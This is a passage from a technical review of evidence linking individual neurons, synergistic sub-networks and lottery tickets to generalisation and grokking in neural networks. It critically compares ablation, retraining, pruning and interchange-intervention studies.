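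The damage in the second layer is probably low because its neurons are redundant. A later layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier one, since processing cannot add any. If its individual neurons are still more informative, they must share more of that information, so losing any one of them does less harm.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer separately, the results mostly reversed. Ablating neurons with low mutual information usually did less damage than ablating random ones, and ablating those with high mutual information did more. Ranking by KL selectivity gave similar results, with exceptions. In the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST networks, for instance, ablating neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than random ablation.

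Even a successful ranking may show little more than which neurons are active. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Ablating those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while ablating the other 180 had almost no effect. The 70 were necessary and sufficient within their layer, but any measure of activity would have identified them. The fourth layer, which had 500 neurons, was more redundant. The researchers had to ablate about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy classification. Of those 250, 100 were sufficient for full accuracy but not necessary for it.

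### Does depth explain the whole disagreement?

Depth explains why ranking all of a network's neurons together is misleading, but it doesn't fully account for the results of Morcos and colleagues. When they calculated the correlation between selectivity and damage separately for each layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, it was negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. Separating the layers therefore did not produce the positive relationship that Amjad and colleagues found.

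Cumulative ablation doesn't explain the difference either. Ranadive and colleagues ablated neurons cumulatively within each of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers. They found that selective neurons mattered less than random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last block. In the earliest block, the more selective neurons were mostly in the earlier layers. If earlier layers matter more within a block too, depth should have made ablating selective neurons look more harmful there.

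The type of network may matter more. The convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues compared used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training to give them a standard average and spread. Amjad and colleagues found that their results were less clear with batch normalisation, or when they replaced the ReLU with an S-shaped function. The positive relationship is therefore best established for simple layered ReLU networks without batch normalisation, where mutual information is a useful guide to which neurons matter within a layer. Gutknecht and colleagues later found that vulnerability, which takes the rest of the layer into account, predicted damage well across layers too.

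Choosing random controls from the same layers rules out depth as an explanation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) did this in Pythia-160M, a small language model. It compared 2,672 of the model's 36,864 neurons, chosen because they had close counterparts in another model, GPT-2, with five random sets of other neurons. Each random set had the same number of neurons from every layer as the selected set. Zeroing the selected neurons made the model's predictions much worse, and did more damage than zeroing the random sets.

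A different replacement value would not necessarily have done less damage in the earlier experiments. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation, the opposite of the usual result in GPT-2 small.

Amjad and colleagues measured only test error after damaging the network, and Morcos and colleagues measured only test loss when they ablated single neurons, so neither experiment can distinguish neurons that matter for generalising from neurons that the network needs for all its answers.

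### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation tests particular neurons, not the property that picked them out. Leavitt and Morcos tested selectivity itself with the training penalty described earlier. They trained networks to minimise

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

where classification error is the log-loss on the training labels. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α at zero, training is normal. The researchers trained 20 networks with each setting. These are the results for ResNet18, a convolutional classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

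| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from α = 0 |
| +5 | Higher than at α = 0 | About 25% |

Test accuracy was highest when selectivity was about a third lower than normal. Another classifier, VGG16, lost only 0.5 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of five, and about 1 point at a factor of ten.

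A network could keep its selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations. On average, these also became less selective as the penalty grew, though their selectivity barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. In one type of network, rewarding selectivity made neurons permanently inactive, which could have explained the loss of accuracy. Replacing the ReLU with a function that prevents this left no inactive neurons, but accuracy still fell sharply.

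The effect of lowering selectivity depended on depth. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in only the first three layers, accuracy rose in ResNet18 and hardly changed in ResNet20, a smaller classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Penalising it in only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered ResNet20's.

This is evidence about selectivity rather than about particular neurons. A normal network may still depend heavily on its selective neurons, because a network can come to rely on a feature that it could have learned to do without. The evidence also doesn't show that networks can do without individually informative neurons. In the table of imaginary neurons, the one that splits the digits in half has lower class selectivity but more mutual information than the detector of 3s. Morcos and colleagues found a similar contrast in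 real networks, where batch normalisation lowered class selectivity and raised mutual information. Penalising selectivity may therefore preserve a neuron's information about the label, or even increase it.

The experiment comes closer to measuring generalisation than the ablation studies do, because its test accuracies come from undamaged networks. But it does not compare them with training accuracies, so the gain of 2 points could mean either that the networks learned the training images better or that what they learned applied better to new images.

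The strength and timing of the penalty also matter. As described earlier, Ranadive and colleagues found that a penalty introduced at the start of training made ResNet-50 worse, but they had set α to −20. With α at −1, starting the penalty immediately made little difference. When they applied a strong penalty for only the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. They also repeated their ablations during training and found that ablating selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more harm near the start than later, though always less than ablating random neurons.

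### Synergistic neurons in networks that learn XOR

Amjad and colleagues acknowledged that scores for single neurons miss information that neurons carry only in combination, and proposed using partial information decomposition instead. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) combined such a measure with ablation in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*.

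They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, on one of two tasks. Each input was a pair of bits. In the XOR task, the correct output was the XOR of the two bits, and in the COPY task it was simply the first bit. For every pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated

synergy = I(X₁, X₂; L) − the larger of I(X₁; L) and I(X₂; L)

where X₁ and X₂ are the neurons' activations and L is the activity of the whole next layer. This is the synergy given by the MMI rule, which they divided by the pair's total information to get a proportion. They averaged each neuron's synergy over all its partners in the layer, then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. They repeated the procedure on networks trained with dropout. Their figures give 20 networks for each comparison, although their methods section describes only ten per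 setting.

Removing the most synergistic neurons hurt performance more than removing the least synergistic ones, especially on XOR. Dropout made the COPY networks robust enough to lose more than half of their neurons, most synergistic first, before performance suffered. The XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic neurons even with dropout. The main results held with layers of 20 neurons and with I_min as the redundancy function.

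A minimal XOR network suggests why. Suppose one neuron is on only for the input (1, 0) and another only for (0, 1), and the next layer outputs 1 if either is on. Each neuron alone carries 0.31 bits about the output and the pair carries 1 bit, so their synergy is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 bits. Ablating either neuron makes the network wrong on one of the four inputs. In the COPY task, one neuron can carry the whole answer. Two such neurons have a synergy of 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the network still works after either is ablated if the next layer needs only one.

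However, high pairwise synergy doesn't always make a neuron hard to replace. If we duplicate each neuron in the minimal XOR network, each of the resulting four neurons has 0.69 bits of synergy with two partners and none with its own duplicate, an average of 0.46 bits. But ablating any one of them has no effect, because its duplicate turns on for the same input. This is the objection from Gutknecht and colleagues described earlier. Vulnerability avoids the problem because it is 0 for every neuron here. Cumulative ablation reduces the problem in practice because it eventually removes the duplicates too.

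Inactive neurons could also have contributed to the result. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR, so some neurons in a layer of ten may do nothing. An inactive neuron has zero synergy with every partner, so it ranks at the bottom, and removing it does not affect performance. The difference between removing the most and the least synergistic neurons might therefore partly reflect whether those neurons were active. Ranking the same neurons by activity or by individual information would show how much synergy adds to predicting which neurons matter, but Proca and colleagues compared only the two ends of the synergy ranking.

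In other experiments, they measured synergy without ablating anything. They trained simulated agents to find a reward whose position depended on the XOR of two bits, and then of three bits. Synergy rose during training on the three-bit version, although the agents never solved it perfectly. Synergy can therefore be higher when agents are trained to combine more sources of information, even if they don't fully succeed.

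The XOR and COPY experiments cannot measure generalisation because the networks trained on all four possible two-bit inputs. A network that had memorised the four answers would behave exactly like one that had learned the rule. Telling them apart requires a task with enough possible inputs to keep some out of training, such as modular addition.

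## Does retraining a synergistic sub-network show that it causes grokking?

Ablating neurons can lower accuracy even if the neurons are unimportant, because of decoder mismatch. Clauw and colleagues therefore avoided ablation in their 2022 digit study. They retrained the selected neurons and measured the network's resulting accuracy. Two years later, they used the same approach to argue that synergistic neurons cause grokking.

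### Retraining digit classifiers

For the digit study, the researchers trained 20 networks on MNIST, each from different random starting weights. Every network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and reached at least 96% accuracy on both training and test images. Within each layer, they scored every set of up to six neurons together with the label, as described earlier.

By this measure, redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy dominated the last. Clauw and colleagues took this to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who had found more redundancy in later layers. Both results could be right, because some of the relationships among neurons that the O-information counts have nothing to do with the label.

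The researchers then retrained the most synergistic set of neurons in each layer while freezing the rest. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons and with the neurons that individually had the most information about the label, which they estimated in two ways. Accuracy fell least with the synergistic neurons. Neither set of individually informative neurons did much better than the random ones.

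This suggests that choosing neurons as a group works better than choosing them one at a time, perhaps because the most informative neurons often duplicate one another. But freezing a neuron only stops its weights from changing. If the frozen neurons stayed active, they may have helped the retrained ones, so the result would not show what the synergistic neurons can do alone.

### Synergy during grokking

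For the 2024 study, Clauw and colleagues switched to addition modulo 97. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs and repeated each experiment with five sets of starting weights.

They grouped neurons with similar activations into ten clusters, then calculated the O-information of all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters. At each point in training, they took the lowest score as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. The two scores can come from different clusters, so synergy and redundancy can rise at the same time.

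The speed of grokking depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With weak weight decay (0.1), the researchers distinguished five phases.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Size of most synergistic set | Performance on test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | – | – |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Grows | Loss peaks |
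| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Shrinks | Loss has a small peak |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | Grows | – |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | – | Accuracy rises |

With stronger weight decay (2.0), the network went straight from emergence to decoupling and generalised sooner. It also skipped divergence when the researchers used no weight decay, multiplied the starting weights by 8 and held their overall size constant. In that case, redundancy fell before synergy rose.

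Clauw and colleagues think that the network combines features into a generalising sub-network during emergence and discards unneeded combinations during decoupling. But test loss peaks while synergy is rising, and test accuracy improves while synergy is falling, so the early synergy might instead come from neurons that store memorised answers. The synergy score is calculated without the label, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

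Riedl and Rosas argue on theoretical grounds that synergy should appear late. If an answer depends on several features jointly, improving any one of them hardly helps, so the network learns simpler, redundant features first. They predict that a network is mostly redundant while it memorises and shifts abruptly to synergy when it generalises. As of October 2026, they called this a conjecture that the 2024 study "partially supported". The study fits the prediction only loosely, because synergy peaked before test accuracy jumped and was already falling during the jump.

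A later study, also co-authored by Stramaglia, found a shift in the opposite direction. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025) used tensor networks, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to classify tiny images of dresses, sneakers and bags. The O-information among the model's three class scores went from negative to positive at about the time accuracy improved. On satellite images, where the model generalised poorly, the O-information stayed negative.

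This result shows that a change from redundancy to synergy is not a general sign of generalisation. The direction can depend on which part of the model a researcher measures. The result doesn't refute the 2024 study, because the variables here were class scores instead of hidden neurons. A confident classifier raises one score and lowers the others, which makes the scores redundant. The example was also an unusual case of grokking, since overall training accuracy levelled off near 70% and the model recognised fewer than 10% of the bags in the test set.

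### Does an early peak predict grokking?

Clauw and colleagues also reported that a small, early peak in synergy could predict grokking. They compared seven settings:

| Setting | Values that led to grokking | Values that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.1 and 2 | 10 and 50 |
| Multiplier on starting weights | 8 | 1 and 50 |

The peak appeared in the three settings that led to grokking. The researchers say they would need more models and statistical tests to confirm the pattern.

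The two failures with high weight decay are not very informative. The training method, AdamW, normally shrinks each weight by the learning rate times the weight decay at every step. With the study's learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of each weight per step, and a weight decay of 50 removes 150%, which reverses the weight's sign. These networks may have been unable to learn even their training examples. Low synergy would then distinguish networks that learn from networks that don't, whereas a predictor of grokking has to distinguish networks that later generalise from networks that only memorise.

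An early signal is also weak evidence of a cause. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 small transformers on modular multiplication and related tasks, and 179 of them grokked. The signal, which was the extent to which hidden neurons shared the same dominant pattern, often appeared before grokking. But memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs, and by a wider margin on average. The signal's timing was also only weakly related to the timing of grokking (a rank correlation of 0.18).

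Sivasankar called the signal a causal precursor of grokking in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the claim partly because the supporting intervention had never changed the signal itself. The evidence that the synergy peak causes grokking has the same weakness, because Clauw and colleagues changed weight decay and starting weights, either of which could affect synergy and generalisation separately.

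### Training the sub-network alone

Their more direct test of causation had three steps.

1. Find the most synergistic set of clusters during emergence. In the network with weak weight decay, use delayed emergence instead.
2. Set all the other hidden neurons to zero and train the selected ones in isolation.
3. Compare test accuracy with that of the full network and that of the complement trained in the same way.

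| Training setting | Result for the synergistic sub-network |
|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | About as accurate as the full network, but accuracy rose less suddenly |
| Weight decay 2.0 | Grokked in fewer epochs than the full network |
| Starting weights multiplied by 8 | Grokked at about the same time as the full network |

Clauw and colleagues conclude from these preliminary findings that the sub-networks are causally related to generalisation. However, they acknowledge that the contrast with the complement was "not that large" in the last two models in the table, which went directly through emergence. They suggest that the clusters did not identify the right neurons accurately enough. The paper's sentence on the complement's result for weight decay 0.1 is unfinished.

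The complement's success is a serious problem for the causal claim. If the complement generalises nearly as well when trained alone, without the synergistic neurons, then the network doesn't need those neurons to grok. The complement may well have been the smaller of the two sets, since the synergistic set was growing during emergence, but the description of the test doesn't give the number of neurons in either.

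Inaccurate clusters could explain the result, since important neurons might have ended up on both sides. The test would then have failed to isolate the sub-network it was meant to examine, and would support neither conclusion. Synergy might still matter, because the complement could have developed its own during retraining. The researchers do not report measuring this.

### What a sub-network can learn

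Suppose a trained network uses only 125 of its 250 hidden neurons, and the other 125 have outgoing weights of zero. Ablating the unused half does not change the network's output. But if an experimenter gives each half new starting weights and trains it alone, both may learn to add. The retraining test would then fail to distinguish the neurons the original network used from those it didn't.

This could easily happen with 250 neurons. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network with only 48 neurons in its hidden layer to add modulo 67. Addition modulo 97 is a somewhat larger task and the networks differ in other ways, but many subsets of 250 neurons could probably learn it.

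The starting weights matter a great deal here, and Clauw and colleagues don't specify them for the 2024 test. There are three possibilities.

| Weights at the start of retraining | How the choice of neurons could affect the result |
|---|---|
| New random weights | Only through the number of neurons |
| The network's original starting weights | Also through lucky starting weights |
| The weights at the time of selection | Also through what the neurons had already learned |

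In the first case, it cannot matter which neurons are chosen. Every neuron in the hidden layer has the same connections to the inputs and outputs, and its starting weights come from the same distribution. Once the experimenter draws new weights, 100 synergistic neurons are equivalent to any other 100.

The digit study is ambiguous on the same point, because its text refers to initial weights while a figure caption refers to re-initialised ones. The synergistic neurons did better than random ones in that study, so something useful may have carried over from the trained network, perhaps the original starting weights or the frozen neurons.

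An experimenter could avoid this ambiguity by ablating the unselected neurons and retraining only the later layers, as in the earlier test for decoder mismatch. The selected neurons could not then learn a new function. Even if the retrained network generalised, though, that would not show that the intact network had used those neurons.

### Lottery tickets and random masks

Clauw and colleagues took the idea of retraining from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). It holds that a large network with random starting weights contains small sub-networks that can learn the task about as well by themselves. To find one, a researcher

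1. trains the full network,
2. removes the smallest weights (known as pruning),
3. resets the remaining weights to their original starting values, and
4. trains what is left.

A mask lists the weights to keep, and the resulting sub-network is called a ticket. Frankle and Carbin found "winning" tickets that learned faster and generalised better than the full network.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) later tested whether the particular weights in a ticket mattered. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, they examined three ways of choosing tickets for image classifiers, including a version of the original method that prunes only once. They first chose tickets using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained them on the real images. The tickets did as well as before. Next they shuffled each mask within its layer, which kept the number of weights per layer but replaced the chosen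 connections with random ones, and this didn't hurt performance either.

They did not even need the trained network. They set a simple proportion of weights to keep in each layer and chose the weights at random. With 90% of one classifier's weights removed, these random tickets reached 93.77% accuracy, compared with 93.66% for lottery tickets and 93.70% for the full network.

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) obtained similar results for four methods that prune a network before training. Shuffling the masks within layers, or drawing new starting weights, left accuracy the same or improved it. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) found that these changes barely altered the distribution of the remaining weights, which may explain why accuracy did not fall.

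So a ticket can match the full network even if its particular connections are irrelevant, but this is not true of all tickets. Su and colleagues found that the choice of weights mattered when they reset the weights to their values from partway through training instead of from the start. Frankle and colleagues report that shuffling also lowers accuracy when researchers prune the smallest weights after training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a newer search method whose tickets consistently beat their shuffled versions, especially when few weights remained. Researchers can tell which kind of ticket they have found only by comparing it with random masks.

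These checks concern individual weights, whereas Clauw and colleagues selected whole neurons. For methods that remove whole units, *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that training the smaller network from scratch worked as well as continuing from its trained weights, or better. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for the filters of convolutional networks. Even if the trained weights are worth keeping, a sub-network's success after a complete restart is weak evidence of what its neurons did before.

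### Tickets from networks that have grokked

Minegishi and colleagues applied the lottery ticket procedure to grokking, with better controls. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 40% of a table of additions modulo 67. Once it had generalised, they removed 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained the resulting sub-network, which they call a grokked ticket. Its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy, so the long delay between memorising and generalising nearly disappeared. They found a similar effect in a transformer and on several other tasks.

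They then tested three other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket starts with smaller weights overall | Full networks with starting weights scaled down to the same total size | Generalised much later than the ticket |
| The ticket has fewer weights | Networks pruned to the same extent at random or by three standard methods | None matched the ticket, and the standard methods did worse than the full network |
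| Any mask from a trained network helps | Masks taken at different times in training | Masks from before the network had generalised did not lead to full generalisation |

The last comparison is especially useful because the researchers varied only when they took the mask, keeping the procedure and the starting weights the same. But they did not shuffle the grokked ticket's mask within each layer, so the ticket's advantage could partly come from the proportion of weights kept in each layer.

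A mask can hold a lot of information about the solution the first network found. This network had 57,500 weights between the input and the hidden neurons (67 × 500 + 500 × 48). A mask that keeps 40% of them can carry up to 0.97 bits per weight, or about 56,000 bits in total. Choosing which of 250 neurons to keep can carry at most 250 bits. This may be why the timing of the masks mattered for Minegishi and colleagues, while Clauw and colleagues' sub-networks generalised even when taken before test accuracy rose. The mask may preserve part of a learned solution, while the choice of neurons may do little more than set the size of a new network.

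In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had memorised its training examples. They compared average test accuracy after ordinary training with weight decay, pruning that left the remaining weights unchanged, and a combination of the two.

| Epochs | Weight decay | Pruning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 100% | 84% | 99% |
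| 2,000 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Removing weights was therefore enough to turn a network that had memorised into one that mostly generalised. This is stronger evidence for a generalising sub-network than retraining is, because the remaining weights kept the values they had in the memorising network. But the pruning method used the training examples to learn which weights to remove, so it may have built a new solution from the available weights instead of uncovering an existing one.

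When a grokked ticket becomes available also limits what retraining it can show about the cause of grokking. Good masks appeared only as the original network generalised, and the mask changed fastest while test accuracy was rising. A new network given such a mask generalises sooner, so the mask can help cause generalisation in that network. But the original network did not have the mask in advance, and the same weight changes may have improved both its sub-network and its test accuracy.

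### Comparisons the 2024 test lacked

The 2024 test compared the synergistic sub-network with the full network and the complement, but omitted some comparisons that the researchers had made two years earlier.

| Comparison | Clauw and colleagues, digits (2022) | Clauw and colleagues, grokking (2024) | Minegishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selection by another measure | Yes | No | Yes |
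| Complement trained alone | No | Yes | No |
| Selections from different stages of the same training run | No | No | Yes |
| Starting weights of equal overall size | No | No | Yes |

Retraining random sets of neurons of the same size would have been the most useful addition. If these grokked as quickly as the synergistic set, the result would show only that a smaller network can learn modular addition. Riedl and Rosas also recommend random sets of equal size for checking an O-information score, so the same sets could be used for both. Retraining a highly redundant set of the same size would help separate the effect of synergy from the effect of selecting neurons in general.

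The 2024 paper proposed disabling synergistic sub-networks during training, but there is little sign of a direct follow-up. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists only the 2022 and 2024 studies under Clauw's name. The complement test gives a rough idea of what to expect. The network might form new synergistic groups from other neurons, so researchers would need to track synergy throughout training to tell whether the network had generalised without it.

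Riedl and Rosas instead predict that if a training penalty suppressed relationships among groups of neurons, the network would still memorise but would generalise late or not at all. Such a penalty would target synergy more directly than disabling particular neurons does. But it might also slow memorisation, because a network has to combine both inputs to recall that 90 plus 10 gives 3, just as it does when it applies the rule. In that case, the delay in generalising could reflect a general difficulty in combining inputs.

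## What stronger causal evidence links sub-networks to generalisation?

Other researchers have tested more directly whether part of a network produces its generalising answers. They found these parts by reverse-engineering the network, pruning it or looking for patterns in its weights, without using an information measure. Their experiments provide a standard for judging the evidence for the synergy account of grokking.

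### Separating the rule from memory

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. To add a and b, it

1. turns each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, w × a or w × b, where w = 2πk ÷ 113 and the whole number k is called a frequency,
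2. combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using trigonometric identities,
3. gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum, and
4. adds up the scores from several frequencies.

The network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.4.

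The logits for all the pairs form a table, and any such table is a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues could therefore remove some waves and keep others. They defined two measures:

restricted loss = log-loss with only the key-frequency waves in a + b (and a constant)

excluded loss = log-loss on training examples without those waves, but with everything else

Suppose the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score is the sum of a contribution from the rule and one from memory. Halfway through training, memory still increases this difference on training pairs but reduces it on new ones.

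| Pair | From the rule | From memory | Whole network | Rule only (restricted) | Memory only (excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair, halfway | +3 | +5 | +8 | +3 | +5 |
| New pair, halfway | +3 | −5 | −2 | +3 | – |
| Training pair, after grokking | +8 | 0 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| New pair, after grokking | +8 | 0 | +8 | +8 | – |

Halfway through, the network gets the new pair wrong even though the rule alone would get it right, so restricted loss detects the rule before test accuracy does. Excluded loss measures how well the network could still do from memory, so it uses only training pairs, where memory can help.

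The real network memorised the training data in the first 1,400 epochs, while both training loss and excluded loss fell. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. The network was shifting from memorised answers to the rule, though its accuracy hardly changed. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

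In the finished network, removing any one of the key frequencies significantly increased the loss. Removing all the other waves reduced the loss by 70%, though it was already tiny. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the key frequencies to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

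This evidence avoids several problems with ablation because the waves are removed from the logits themselves, so no later layer can mishandle the result or compensate for the removal. However, editing the output doesn't identify the neurons that produced it. Nanda and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a simple formula based on a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy.

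The clean result does not extend to every arithmetic task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied the same measures to modular subtraction, where restricted loss was significantly worse than the full network's loss, so the key frequencies alone were not fully sufficient. The method also requires researchers to know the algorithm already, and it takes the key frequencies from the fully trained network. It can show when a rule formed, but Nanda and colleagues could not use it to predict when a network would grok.

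### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a generalising sub-network made of whole neurons. Each input in their task was a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, and it had to learn which three numbers determined the label.

To find the sub-network, the researchers removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first. They kept the smallest set that gave the same answers as the full network on every input they checked. After grokking, this set contained six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Before grokking, it was orders of magnitude larger.

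They then followed this sparse set of six or eight neurons back through training, along with a random set of the same size and the sparse set's complement. All three had similar average weights until shortly before grokking, when the sparse set's weights grew rapidly. At the transition, the sparse set began to reproduce the full network's test answers by itself, while the complement became worse at doing so.

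The researchers chose the sparse set for matching the full network, so its success at the end of training partly reflects that choice. The complement's decline is more informative, because running the complement alone amounts to ablating the sparse set. The decline is therefore evidence that the network needs the sparse set to generalise. But agreement on test examples alone cannot establish that the set is specific to generalisation.

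The dense part of the network also generalises in a limited way, rather than only memorising. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers. For example, if it had memorised 90 + 10, it could also answer 10 + 90.

The sparse networks also show how an information measure could miss important neurons. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the eight-neuron networks have one neuron for each of the eight combinations of three numbers that are each +1 or −1. Exactly one neuron would then be on for any input. Without one of them, the other seven would still reveal the label, because all seven are off only for the missing neuron's combination. Each neuron would therefore have a vulnerability of zero within the group. Yet unless the later weights changed, ablating one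 would leave the output with no signal for an eighth of the inputs, and all of that damage would be decoder mismatch.

### Giving the network something it can only memorise

A grokked network may use the learned rule to answer its training examples, so comparing training and test accuracy can fail to reveal a generalising sub-network. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) solved this problem by giving some training examples wrong labels, which the network could only memorise.

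In one experiment, networks with 500 hidden neurons were trained on half of the additions modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay or dropout, a network memorised about 1,650 corrupted examples and still learned modular addition, reaching almost 100% accuracy on both the training set, wrong labels included, and the test set.

To sort the neurons, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that neurons that add have periodic weights. As the input number increases, the weight rises and falls like a wave. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how far one frequency dominates:

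IPR = Σ sᵢ⁴ ÷ (Σ sᵢ²)²

where sᵢ is the strength of frequency i in the neuron's weights. If there are four frequencies with strengths of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the IPR is 16 ÷ 16 = 1. If all four strengths are 1, it is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. The researchers averaged this ratio over each neuron's weights from the first number, from the second number and to the output. The averages formed two groups, one high and one low. They then removed neurons one at a time, starting from either end of the ranking.

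| Neurons removed first | Test accuracy | Accuracy on correctly labelled training examples | Accuracy on corrupted training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Highest IPR | Falls | Falls | Stays high |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Each removal harms the ability that the other spares, so neither result can come from general damage. The first row also shows sufficiency, since the remaining neurons still generalise without the memorising ones.

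The middle column shows why the corrupted labels were necessary. Correctly labelled training examples depended on the same neurons as test examples. If removing the high-IPR neurons reduced accuracy on both from 100% to 1% and left accuracy on the corrupted examples at 100%, overall training accuracy would fall by 64 points, because 65% of the training examples are correctly labelled. The specificity score that Barez and colleagues proposed would then be 99 ÷ (99 + 64), or 0.61, with overall training accuracy as the control, and 99 ÷ (99 + 0), or 1, with accuracy on the corrupted examples as the control.

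Doshi and colleagues stress that the generalising neurons work collectively. Each neuron contributes the wave needed for addition along with several unwanted ones, which cancel only when the network sums the outputs of many neurons, so testing one neuron at a time would reveal little. The IPR works here because theory predicts periodic weights for modular addition, but the test with corrupted labels could also be applied to neurons chosen by synergy.

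### Predicting the new answer

An interchange intervention tests whether the model's answer changes to a particular new answer that a proposed algorithm predicts, whereas ablation tests whether the answer gets worse. The intervention has four steps.

1. Propose an algorithm for the task and match one of its intermediate values to part of the network.
2. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of that part.
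3. Run it on another input, the base, while replacing the part's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

A network that adds modulo 6 could calculate the answer's remainders after division by 2 and by 3 separately, because together they determine a number from 0 to 5. In this example, the base is 1 + 3 = 4, with remainders 0 and 1, and the source is 2 + 3 = 5, with remainders 1 and 2. Moving only the first remainder from the source to the base gives remainders 1 and 1, which belong to the number 1. If the network works this way, it should now answer 1, although neither sum has that answer. Random damage would rarely have this effect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the predicted answer the counterfactual label.

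Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. A network can answer every question correctly and still score poorly on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but agrees with an algorithm with two intermediate values on only 26 of 32 swaps (81.25%). Eight of the 32 swap an input with itself, which cannot change a correct answer. Without these, the accuracy is 75%.

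In *From Groups to Rings* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues applied this test to transformers that had grokked the operations of more abstract number systems called algebras. Many algebras split into independent components, much as arithmetic modulo 6 splits into arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo 3, and the researchers tested whether the networks calculated these components separately. Interchange accuracy was at least 0.97 for all 11 commutative algebras (those in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter).

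Zheng and colleagues examined the network's mistakes, because a network that is nearly always right might seem to treat the components separately just by getting them all right. The mistakes stayed within separate components 3.8 times as often as expected by chance. In the example with remainders, a network making such a mistake would get one remainder wrong and the other right. For non-commutative groups, in which order matters, only some networks matched the predicted components, and larger networks succeeded in cases where smaller ones did not.

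Interchange interventions give the strongest evidence so far of what a part of a grokked network does. They give weaker evidence that the part is used for generalising rather than memorising, because the network might use the same components to store answers. Ruling that out would require a control such as the one with corrupted labels.

### Attention heads and simpler weights

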